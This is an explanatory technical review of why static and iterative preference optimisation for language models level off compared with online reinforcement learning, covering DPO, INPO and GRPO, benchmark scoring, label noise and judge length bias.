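# Why static and iterative preference optimisation level off, and whether online reinforcement learning goes further

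## What are static, iterative and online preference training?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it has usually also learned to imitate a smaller set of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

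A developer can train a model on the comparisons in three ways. In static training, which papers call offline, the developer collects the comparisons once and trains on that fixed set. In iterative training, the developer works in rounds, and the latest model writes new answers for comparison before each round. In online training, the model writes new answers at every step. The question is whether gains from static and iterative training run out sooner than gains from online training, and if so, why. Posing it properly takes a little mathematics, because some of the suspected causes lie in the training objective and others in the data, the reward model or the labeller.

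### From preference pairs to a loss

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. It computes this probability one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so an answer is a sequence of choices, and early tokens affect which continuations the model tries.

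A preference pair consists of a prompt, the answer the labeller preferred ($y_w$, for "winning") and the other answer ($y_l$, for "losing"). The labeller may be a person, another model acting as judge, a reward model or a test with a known result. To turn such choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the chance that the labeller prefers one answer depends on the gap between the two scores:

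$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Since only the gap matters, two bad answers can produce the same data as two good ones. The model also gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a labeller who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

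The hidden scores are unknown, so the traditional approach estimates them. A reward model is a network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its training raises the number for $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ across the collected pairs, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The developer then trains the policy to score well:

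$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself generates. The second is a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training. KL divergence measures this departure as the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, averaged over answers sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

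Maximising this objective normally means reinforcement learning, with the policy writing answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes that need. The objective has an exact optimum, in which the reward of an answer is fixed, up to a constant for each prompt, by how much more probable the best policy makes it than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward, and the constant cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

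$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The logarithm of this ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as the answer's reward, which is why Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. The subtraction gives the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers, and $\sigma$ turns that gap into a predicted probability that the labeller chose as they did. The negative logarithm makes the loss high when that probability is low.

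At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted probability is 50 per cent for every pair. If training then makes the preferred answer ten times as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the predicted probability rises to only 61 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.1, but to 91 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.5. With a small $\beta$, the policy can therefore move far from the reference model before the loss on a pair becomes small.

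Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. The weight ranges from close to full for a pair that the policy orders the wrong way round to almost none for one it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found in their experiments that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

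### How often the answers change

The DPO loss can be computed on pairs of answers from any source. In the original method, the reference model writes two answers to each prompt, people compare them, and the policy is trained on the resulting dataset. Developers who reuse a public dataset, with answers from another model, can first fine-tune their own model on the preferred answers so that the reference model resembles the source of the data. Both versions are static, meaning that the pairs stay fixed while training changes the policy. Over time, the pairs come to represent answers the policy no longer gives. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch as a main reason for the interest in renewing the pairs.

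*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the regimes on one scale. It uses two copies of the model, one that is trained and one that generates answers. The scale is $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the generating copy.

| Regime | Refresh interval $s$ | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Static | infinite | a model fixed before training, possibly a different one |
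| Iterative | large, typically a whole pass over the data | the policy at the start of the round |
| Semi-online | small (5, 10 or 100 in their experiments) | the policy some updates ago |
| Online | 1 | the current policy |

The border between iterative and semi-online training is a matter of convention. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following experiments, 32 updates covered all the prompts once, so a scheme that refreshed every 100 updates would do so less often than an iterative scheme that refreshed after each pass.

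Papers use these terms differently. Liu and colleagues call both round-by-round and step-by-step renewal "online". Zhao and colleagues instead distinguish off-policy learning, which uses answers that the current policy did not write, from on-policy learning, which uses answers that it did. By their definition, answers reused from an earlier version of the same model count as off-policy, so most of an iterative round is off-policy.

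Changing $s$ tends to change other parts of the training setup too. New answers need new labels, and people cannot supply them during training at a reasonable cost, so online training relies on an automatic labeller. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues had a reward model score several answers per prompt and paired the highest with the lowest. For mathematics, they used a checkable reward, which a program computes by rule, here by comparing the final answer with a known one. They paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped the prompt if the answers were all correct or all incorrect. An experiment that compares static training on human choices with online training on reward-model scores therefore changes both the labeller and the regime.

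The developer also chooses whether to keep the reference model fixed for the whole run or replace it with a recent copy of the policy. Replacing it resets the penalty, which then depends only on the policy's distance from that copy. After several resets, the policy can end up far from where it began.

Renewing the answers also takes computing power. In most of their runs, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and another 8 to generate answers. A larger $s$ eases the burden, because the copy that writes the answers can produce all of an interval's answers in parallel while training continues.

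### PPO, GRPO and the choice of loss

The training regime and the loss are separate choices. DPO works well at $s = 1$, and Lanchantin and colleagues ran it that way in the same pipeline as a reinforcement-learning loss. In this literature, "online reinforcement learning" usually means training with the PPO or GRPO loss, both of which normally require answers from the current policy or one very close to it.

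Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) starts with an answer the policy has written and a score for that answer. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score at each point in the answer. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the result was than that estimate. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep each update small, PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, this removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Clipping also makes several updates on one batch of answers tolerable, so in practice PPO often runs at an $s$ slightly above 1. For language models, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward at every token.

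Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. That network is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when the only score arrives at the end of an answer. GRPO instead has the policy write a group of answers to the same question and compares each with its siblings:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

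In the basic version, every token in answer $i$ receives this same advantage, and clipping works as in PPO. For example, if two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to about 2.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64 answers.

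GRPO learns from every answer in the group and, with a graded reward, from how much their rewards differ. Standard DPO learns from two answers and uses only which one ranks higher. Both can use the same reward model or checker.

The original GRPO objective includes a KL penalty against a reference model, but some recent recipes leave it out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and omits the penalty to encourage exploration. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it for the same reason. When such a system improves further than static DPO, either the fresh answers or the missing penalty could explain the difference.

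### The benchmarks

Five tests recur in the evidence. A language model usually judges the responses in AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, while a program can check the answers in GSM8K and MATH.

- AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. The score is a win rate, and a model level with the opponent gets 50 per cent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length.
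- Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered from 200,000 real user queries. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, twice, with the order swapped.
- MT-Bench, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories that range from writing and roleplay to coding.
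- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A typical one asks how many clips Natalia sold in two months. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the split as 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing.
- MATH is harder: 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in five levels of difficulty. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) specifies exact match with the correct final answer as the scoring rule.

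### What counts as a plateau

From here on, a plateau means a stretch of further steps, rounds or data over which a measured score no longer rises by more than its error. Steps are updates within one run. Rounds are the cycles of iterative training, each with new answers. Data means the number of pairs or prompts, which researchers vary by training separate models on sets of different sizes. A score can level off along one of these and still rise along another. If a model stops improving after two passes over 10,000 pairs, it may have learned all it can from those pairs, and the same method might score higher with 50,000.

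The clause about error matters because many of the reported gains are small. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the standard errors are between 1 and 2 points on one maths test and between 4 and 7 on another, AMC23. A three-point rise from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next would be some evidence of improvement on the first test but very little on the second. For the same reason, flat scores on a noisy benchmark are weak evidence that learning has stopped. Li and colleagues want a benchmark to give two models confidence intervals that don't overlap before anyone calls one model better, and they mention that this is hard to achieve for checkpoints from a single training run.

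Two other patterns are often mistaken for a plateau. The first is a lower final score. Lanchantin and colleagues found that static DPO finished below online DPO, but the static run could still have been improving slowly when it ended, or the online run could itself have levelled off at a higher score. Only scores from several points during training can distinguish these cases.

The other is a peak followed by a decline. In over-optimisation, the quality that people care about begins to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. Online training can also decline. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained online DPO on maths problems without refreshing the reference model, the length of the answers collapsed and the reward on held-out problems dropped too. Published tables can hide such a decline because researchers often save checkpoints during training and report the one that does best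 on held-out prompts, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. A run that peaked early and then got worse can therefore look the same as one that rose and stayed level.

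## How soon do the gains from preference training stop?

In most published runs of iterative training, the first two rounds bring nearly all of the improvement. The third usually adds a point or two, adds nothing, or reverses some of the gain. There is less evidence on static training, and it is mixed. One experiment found no benefit from ten times as much data, while DPO on a language model did clearly better with a larger dataset. Few runs of either kind are long enough to distinguish a plateau from slow progress.

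### Static training with more data

The clearest case of static training levelling off comes from biology. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) trained Boltz-2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Boltz-2 refines random noise into atomic coordinates, so it gives a somewhat different structure each time. Researchers can therefore train it on preferences between structures, much as they train a language model on preferences between answers. Exact probabilities require too much computation in this kind of model, so Kalisz and colleagues replaced the log-ratios in the DPO loss with differences in prediction error between the trained model and the reference model.

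The labeller was a formula that compared each predicted structure of calmodulin, a protein of 144 amino acids, with the structure known from crystallography and returned a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means that the two structures have the same overall fold.

In the static version, the model generated all its structures at once. Kalisz and colleagues scored them, paired those above the median with those below it, and trained the model on the pairs until it converged. In the online version, they scored the same total number of structures but spread them over several passes, generating a fresh batch with the current model before each pass.

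Static DPO reached an average score of 0.55 to 0.57 whether it had 100, 500 or 1,000 scored structures. Online DPO scored almost the same as static DPO with 100 structures, but reached 0.708 with 1,000. By the definition used here, static DPO plateaued, at least as the amount of data increased. Lack of training time cannot explain the plateau, because with 1,000 structures a static run took almost 22 hours and an online run about an hour and a half. Static DPO also scored slightly below the average of about 0.60 achieved by generating structures with the original Boltz-2, without further training, and keeping the best tenth.

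The comparison is confounded because the online version replaced its reference model with the current policy at every pass, while the static version kept the original throughout. Kalisz and colleagues attribute the online gains mainly to fresh samples, but a penalty for moving away from the original model would also limit the static score, and adding more pairs would not weaken that penalty. An online run with a fixed reference model would separate the two explanations. The comparison also covers only one protein, with three to five runs per setting. However, Kalisz and colleagues had little reason to want static DPO to look bad, since they were promoting a search technique unrelated to DPO.

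In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) roughly compare dataset sizes for language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, and had it write several answers to each prompt. A reward model paired the best answer with the worst, and the pairs then stayed fixed. The prompts came from HelpSteer2, which supplied about 7,000 pairs in its original form, and UltraFeedback, which supplied about 61,000. The table shows the results for four losses. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model, IPO is a variant meant to reduce overfitting, and POWER-DL is their own method.

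| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, smaller set | AlpacaEval 2, larger set | Arena-Hard, smaller set | Arena-Hard, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.4 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| DPO | 40.9 | 44.2 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
| SimPO | 43.2 | 43.2 | 32.6 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 43.0 | 36.6 | 30.8 | 24.5 |
| POWER-DL | 47.2 | 49.0 | 34.8 | 41.5 |

With DPO, the larger set more than doubled the gain on Arena-Hard. With SimPO, it made no difference on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered the score on Arena-Hard, and with IPO it lowered both scores. So DPO's gains had not stopped at the smaller size, and whether more data helps seems to depend on the loss. Two sizes are too few to draw a curve, however, and the sets also differed in where their prompts came from and in how many candidate answers the model wrote per prompt, which was ten for the smaller set and five for the larger.

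He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, tracked static and online methods throughout training. They trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks (summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), three times per method, with a larger Qwen model as the labeller. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. At its best checkpoint, static DPO won 75.5 per cent of comparisons on average across the tasks. Online DPO won 83.6 per cent, GRPO 85.2 per cent, and DAR, the paper's own online method, 92.4 per cent.

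These scores don't show when each method stopped improving. On helpful dialogue, online PPO won 80.6 per cent, slightly less than static DPO at 81.3 and clearly less than static SimPO at 86.5, although He and colleagues write that all the online methods beat the static ones. They also describe the online preference methods, including online DPO, as converging below the best attainable level. If that is right, preference methods trained on fresh answers still level off, but at a higher level.

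### Iterative training, round by round

More papers give scores for successive rounds of iterative training. In an early one, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on grade-school maths problems, pairing its correct solutions with its incorrect ones. Rashidinejad and Tian ran ordinary DPO in rounds from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a baseline for POWER-DL. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) did the same with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, as a baseline for their own method. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) used INPO as a baseline. INPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption that every answer has a single quality score, and trains the policy to win comparisons against its own latest version. In *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance*, Cho,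 Bonadiman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for a larger one.

| Run | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | GSM8K, % correct | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 (round 4) |
| DPO, Rashidinejad and Tian | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | |
| DPO, Rashidinejad and Tian | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 | |
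| DPO, clean labels, Fu and Xue | Win rate over starting model | 50.0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | |
| DPO, 10% of labels flipped, Fu and Xue | Win rate over starting model | 50.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | |
| INPO, Nan and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.6 | not given | 45.2 | 45.8 | 37.8 (round 6, one run) |
| INPO, Nan and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 36.4 | not given | 52.4 | 50.8 | 33.8 (round 6, one run) |
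| Hint writer, Cho and colleagues | Mean accuracy, % | 44.8 | 47.1 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 48.9 (round 5), 48.4 (round 10) |

In Pang and colleagues' run, the four rounds raised the GSM8K score by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points. The sampling error on a score near 80 per cent is about one point for a test of that size, so the fourth round's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Pang and colleagues presented the run as a success for their method, so they had no incentive to understate the later gains.

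Rashidinejad and Tian's DPO baseline reportedly slowed in the same way. Over three rounds, it gained 6.6, 2.1 and 0.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and 8.6, 6.2 and 1.0 on Arena-Hard. The gains fell sharply in the second round on AlpacaEval 2, but not until the third on Arena-Hard.

POWER-DL, by contrast, was reportedly still gaining in the third round. It replaces DPO's KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over many answers, and adds one that directly raises the probability of preferred answers. It also adjusts the labels during training so that rare types of preference pairs soon stop changing the model. If models trained with a different loss keep improving after DPO has levelled off, then DPO's lack of gains in the third round can't be due to a general limit on iterative training.

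### When labels are wrong

Fu and Xue report the most dramatic results of the three-round studies, but they had deliberately swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a tenth of the training pairs. Under those conditions, their DPO baseline reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7 per cent against GPT-4.1 nano in round two, then fell to 23.4 per cent in round three. With the labels left alone, the same procedure improved each round, and its win rate over the starting model went from 58.2 to 62.0 to 63.9 per cent.

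They repeated the experiment with more of the labels swapped. With 30 per cent swapped, the win rate peaked at 55.4 in round two and then returned to 53.2. At 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information, it drifted from 50.6 to 49.0. At 70 per cent, it fell in every round and ended at 42.8. Wrong labels therefore made the win rate peak earlier and at a lower level.

Some of these changes are too small to trust. Fu and Xue tested on 1,000 prompts, so a win rate near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The drop from 61.5 to 59.7 could be chance. The drop from 28.7 to 23.4 is harder to attribute to chance, as is the drop from 57.4 to 51.1 on prompts from outside the training domain. The 1.9-point rise in the third round with clean labels is weak evidence that training was still working, and the gains had already shrunk from 8.2 points in the first round to 3.8 in the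 second.

Fu and Xue describe the decline as over-optimisation, but the score from the reward model that labelled the pairs also fell, from 0.621 in round two to 0.589 in round three. A simpler explanation is that the policy was learning from labels that contradicted the reward model, and that each round started from the previous round's errors. The latest policy became the reference model after every round, so the penalty then kept the policy close to a model that had already learned some of the wrong preferences.

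TPMM-DPO, Fu and Xue's alternative, changes only the reference model. For each new round, it builds the reference by taking a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. With a tenth of the labels swapped, its win rate rose to 62.9% in round two and 68.4% in round three. With clean labels, it reached 66.1% and then 70.8%. Its third-round gain is larger than the baseline's, which suggests that the choice of reference model explains part of the baseline's slowdown even when the labels are clean.

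The rDPO method, whose loss accounts for a known rate of wrong labels, scored 65.9 under the same 10 per cent noise. Ordinary iterative DPO scored lower in every round, which suggests that correcting for bad labels can help more than another round of training on them.

### The best-measured curves

Nan and colleagues trained every configuration three times, so their curves show the spread across runs. All the methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used 20,000 prompts per round and learned from the same reward model.

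In its first two rounds, INPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 17 points, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The third round added 0.6, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.5. On Arena-Hard, the score fell by 1.5 points in the third round, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The MT-Bench score went from 6.98 to 6.99 out of 10. All three scores can fairly be described as flat from round two to round three.

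But Nan and colleagues also scored AlpacaEval 2 with a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, and INPO's score rose from 51.8 to 53.7 in the third round, with a standard deviation of only 0.4. The larger judge's scores for the same checkpoints on the same 805 instructions had almost levelled off.

The paper's own method, DENPO, adds a term to INPO that keeps the new policy close to its recent answers, and trains a second model as an opponent to supply answers that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. After three rounds DENPO scored 47.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 55.1 on Arena-Hard, ahead of INPO on both. It too had slowed by then, with the third round adding only 1.0 point on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.1 on Arena-Hard, where the standard deviations were 1.5 and 2.2. DENPO therefore appears to have reached higher scores before its gains became small, but three rounds are too few to tell whether it also postponed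 the slowdown.

Nan and colleagues designed DENPO around the idea that INPO explores too little, because it learns only from answers that the current policy already tends to produce. They prove that this can be a severe limit by constructing an example in which INPO stays a fixed distance from the best policy until the number of sampled answers reaches the order of $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. That factor is about 12 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 70 billion when $\beta$ is 0.01.

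The proof concerns a worst case. In the experiments $\beta$ was 0.0025, and INPO still improved by almost 17 points in two rounds, so good answers to ordinary prompts can't be nearly as hard to find as in that worst case. A milder version of the problem could still explain the third round, because once the policy has learned to favour the best answers it commonly writes, further progress depends on answers it rarely writes.

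### Beyond the third round

Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to round six to roughly match the computing time of three rounds of DENPO. The extra rounds made the model worse. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from a peak of 45.2 to 37.8, which was still nine points above the starting model. Its Arena-Hard score fell from a peak of 51.8 to 33.8, below the starting model's 36.4.

This is a peak followed by a decline, but a table that ended at round three would have made it look like a plateau. The result also comes from a single run. DENPO stopped at round three, so the comparison shows that it made better use of the same computing time, but not whether it would also have declined.

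Cho and colleagues' run lasted ten rounds and looks quite different. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to write a short supplement to a task, such as a summary of the question, a list of likely mistakes or a worked example. A larger model, whose parameters stayed fixed, then attempted the task with the supplement attached. The supplement counted as good if the larger model succeeded and bad if it failed. DPO trained the small model on pairs of good and bad supplements, and the updated model wrote new ones for the next round. The tests covered database queries, data-science code, questions that require several documents, and two sets of expert-level questions, each with two different larger models.

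Cho and colleagues report average gains over the larger models working alone of 10, 10, 16, 14, 21, 14, 17, 11, 16 and 14 per cent in rounds one to ten. They consider round five the best and attribute the later fluctuations to overfitting.

The peak at round five is largely due to averaging relative gains. One of the tests, Humanity's Last Exam, was so hard that one of the larger models answered only about 11 of its 432 questions correctly without help. At round five it answered about 23 correctly, a relative gain of 112 per cent, which contributes 11 of the 21 points in the average. One round later it answered about 18 correctly, and those five fewer correct answers account for most of the drop in the average from 21 to 14.

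A plain average of the accuracies, without the conversion to relative gains, fluctuates less. It starts at 44.8 per cent, reaches 48.2 by round three and then stays between 48.0 and 48.9 until round ten. Given the size of the tests, the sampling error is a little under one point. The run therefore levelled off at about round three, with no clear peak or decline afterwards. The same pattern is clearer on the database test, where the accuracy of one of the larger models rose from 64.1 per cent to 75.6, 79.8, 81.0 and 82.5 over the first four rounds, and then varied between 81.5 and 83.0.

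Several features of the setup could have caused this plateau without any defect in iterative DPO. The larger model's ability capped what better supplements could achieve. The DPO rounds also drew on only a few hundred questions per benchmark, so the useful ones may have run out. The supplements also became less varied, and the small model learns less from comparing supplements for a question when they all look alike. Before DPO, it used its eight types of supplement about equally often. By the later rounds, almost all its supplements for the database task paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, and for one of the expert-level tests it wrote only direct answers.

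### How much three rounds can show

The choice of three rounds is largely a convention. *S-SPPO* (2026), for example, follows an earlier method in dividing its prompts into three portions and using one per round. It also compares its models with a widely used model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO. In such a design, the way researchers divide the prompts determines the number of rounds, and nobody has checked whether a fourth would have helped.

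Results from only a few training rounds can mislead. One of Nan and colleagues' baselines was XPO, a version of DPO with an added incentive to explore. Its AlpacaEval 2 scores fell in round two and recovered in round three. If the experiment had ended after two rounds, XPO would have appeared to peak in the first. Similarly, a flat third round doesn't rule out improvement in a fourth.

A round is also a small and variable amount of training. Each INPO round had 109 updates, so three rounds had fewer than 330. Fu and Xue's rounds used 12,000 examples and Nan and colleagues' used 20,000 prompts, each for a single pass. Gains that level off by round three can therefore reflect quite different amounts of training.

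Another reason for caution is that many of the flat or falling curves belong to baselines in papers written to present something better. Fu and Xue report six settings of an extra coefficient in TPMM-DPO, with final win rates from 63.0 to 68.4, but only one learning rate and one penalty strength for ordinary DPO. A better-tuned baseline might have kept rising. Nan and colleagues tried the same four step sizes for both INPO and DENPO, and their results show that step size alone can determine whether three rounds of training help or hurt. INPO did best with the smallest step. With the largest, its AlpacaEval 2 score after three rounds was 26.8, below the starting model's 28.6.

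However, Pang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues also saw the slowdown in the methods they were advocating, and DENPO's gains had become small by its third round. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole pattern to unfair comparisons with neglected baselines. It is reasonable to expect diminishing returns after two or three rounds, but a stable plateau is much less certain because the two longest runs ended differently and neither was repeated.

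Scores from different papers are also not on a common scale, so the heights of their plateaus can't be compared. Rashidinejad and Tian, and separately Nan and colleagues, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard before training it further. It scored 23.0 in one paper and 36.4 in the other. Nan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and an early version of GPT-4 as the opponent, while Rashidinejad and Tian's opponent was GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of judge can also change which model comes out ahead. *LSC-DPO* (2026) retested a set of published checkpoints on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the ranking differed substantially from the one in earlier reports.

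## Could the benchmarks cause the levelling-off?

Flaws in the benchmarks explain some of the flat scores, but probably not most of them. Gains also shrink on tests that don't use a judge model, and at scores well below the maximum. Benchmark errors probably hide a stall more often than they create a false one, because judge models have tended to favour the longer answers that iterative training produces.

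### Win rates near the ceiling

A win rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so a model that improves steadily gains fewer and fewer points against a fixed opponent. Suppose a model starts level with its opponent and each round raises its Bradley-Terry quality score by 1:

| Lead over the opponent | Win rate, % | Points gained in the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | |
| 1 | 73 | 23 |
| 2 | 88 | 15 |
| 3 | 95 | 7 |
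| 4 | 98 | 3 |

A win rate can appear to level off even if every round improves the model equally. An improvement of 0.2 in log-odds adds 5 points to a win rate of 50 per cent but only 0.9 to one of 95 per cent. The standard error shrinks less, from 1.8 points to 0.8 on 805 prompts if each comparison is a plain win or loss, so small improvements also become harder to detect.

Inverting the formula converts a win rate $p$ into a lead, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The conversion is approximate for a benchmark average, because prompts differ in difficulty, but it is accurate enough to test whether compression caused the slowdowns. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, INPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 grew by 0.72 over the first two rounds and by 0.02 in the third. Win rates are most sensitive to changes in the lead near 50 per cent, and INPO levelled off at about 45, so compression can't explain the slowdown.

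The same conversion works for accuracy on a test with right and wrong answers. The gains from Pang and colleagues' four rounds on GSM8K become 0.77, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.03. The middle rounds look slightly better than they did in percentage points, but the fourth still adds almost nothing.

Compression matters more when comparing strong methods. In He and colleagues' experiments, online DPO beat static DPO by 8.1 points, and DAR, which scored closer to the ceiling, beat GRPO by 7.2. After conversion, the gaps are 0.50 and 0.75, so the second is 50% larger than the first despite being smaller in points.

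MT-Bench scores can also be so close to the maximum that they leave little room for improvement. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports an average of 9.58 out of 10 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. How close scores get to the maximum depends on the judge, since scores from different judges differed by about 2 points. INPO's scores stayed flat at about 7, far below the maximum.

### Longer answers

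If a judge favours longer answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more without writing better. With such a judge, a flat win rate while answers get longer suggests that quality may be falling, because the extra length should have raised the score.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that static DPO can greatly amplify a slight bias towards longer answers once the policy moves away from the training data. In one of their datasets, of conversations with an assistant, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as either. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the reward's variance on the models' own answers.

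Park and colleagues then added a length term, $\alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$, to the reward gap inside the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A pair changes the policy less when the preferred answer is longer, because the length term already accounts for part of the preference, and more when the preferred answer is shorter.

On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass over the data), when its answers were almost twice as long as before training. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not. The length-regularised run improved steadily throughout. Compared with ordinary DPO, it finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence.

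Park and colleagues attribute the early plateau to length exploitation together with the bias of the GPT-4 judge. That bias may well have exaggerated the initial jump, but it is unlikely to have created the regularised model's lead, because the same judge scored both runs and a preference for length would have lowered the regularised model's score. The ordinary run had apparently stopped improving before the model had learned all it could from the same pairs. The plateau was therefore a problem of training as well as measurement, at least for the one 2.8-billion-parameter model they tested.

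The remedy doesn't always work so well. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the same length term shortened iterative DPO's answers only from an average of 1,709 to 1,613, and the win rate barely changed, from 13.13 to 13.07 per cent.

### What changes once length is controlled

Iteration can compound the bias, because a model that favours long answers also supplies the next round's pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a DPO model's own implicit reward to label the pairs. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty in the reward, they were on average 21 characters shorter than the losing ones.

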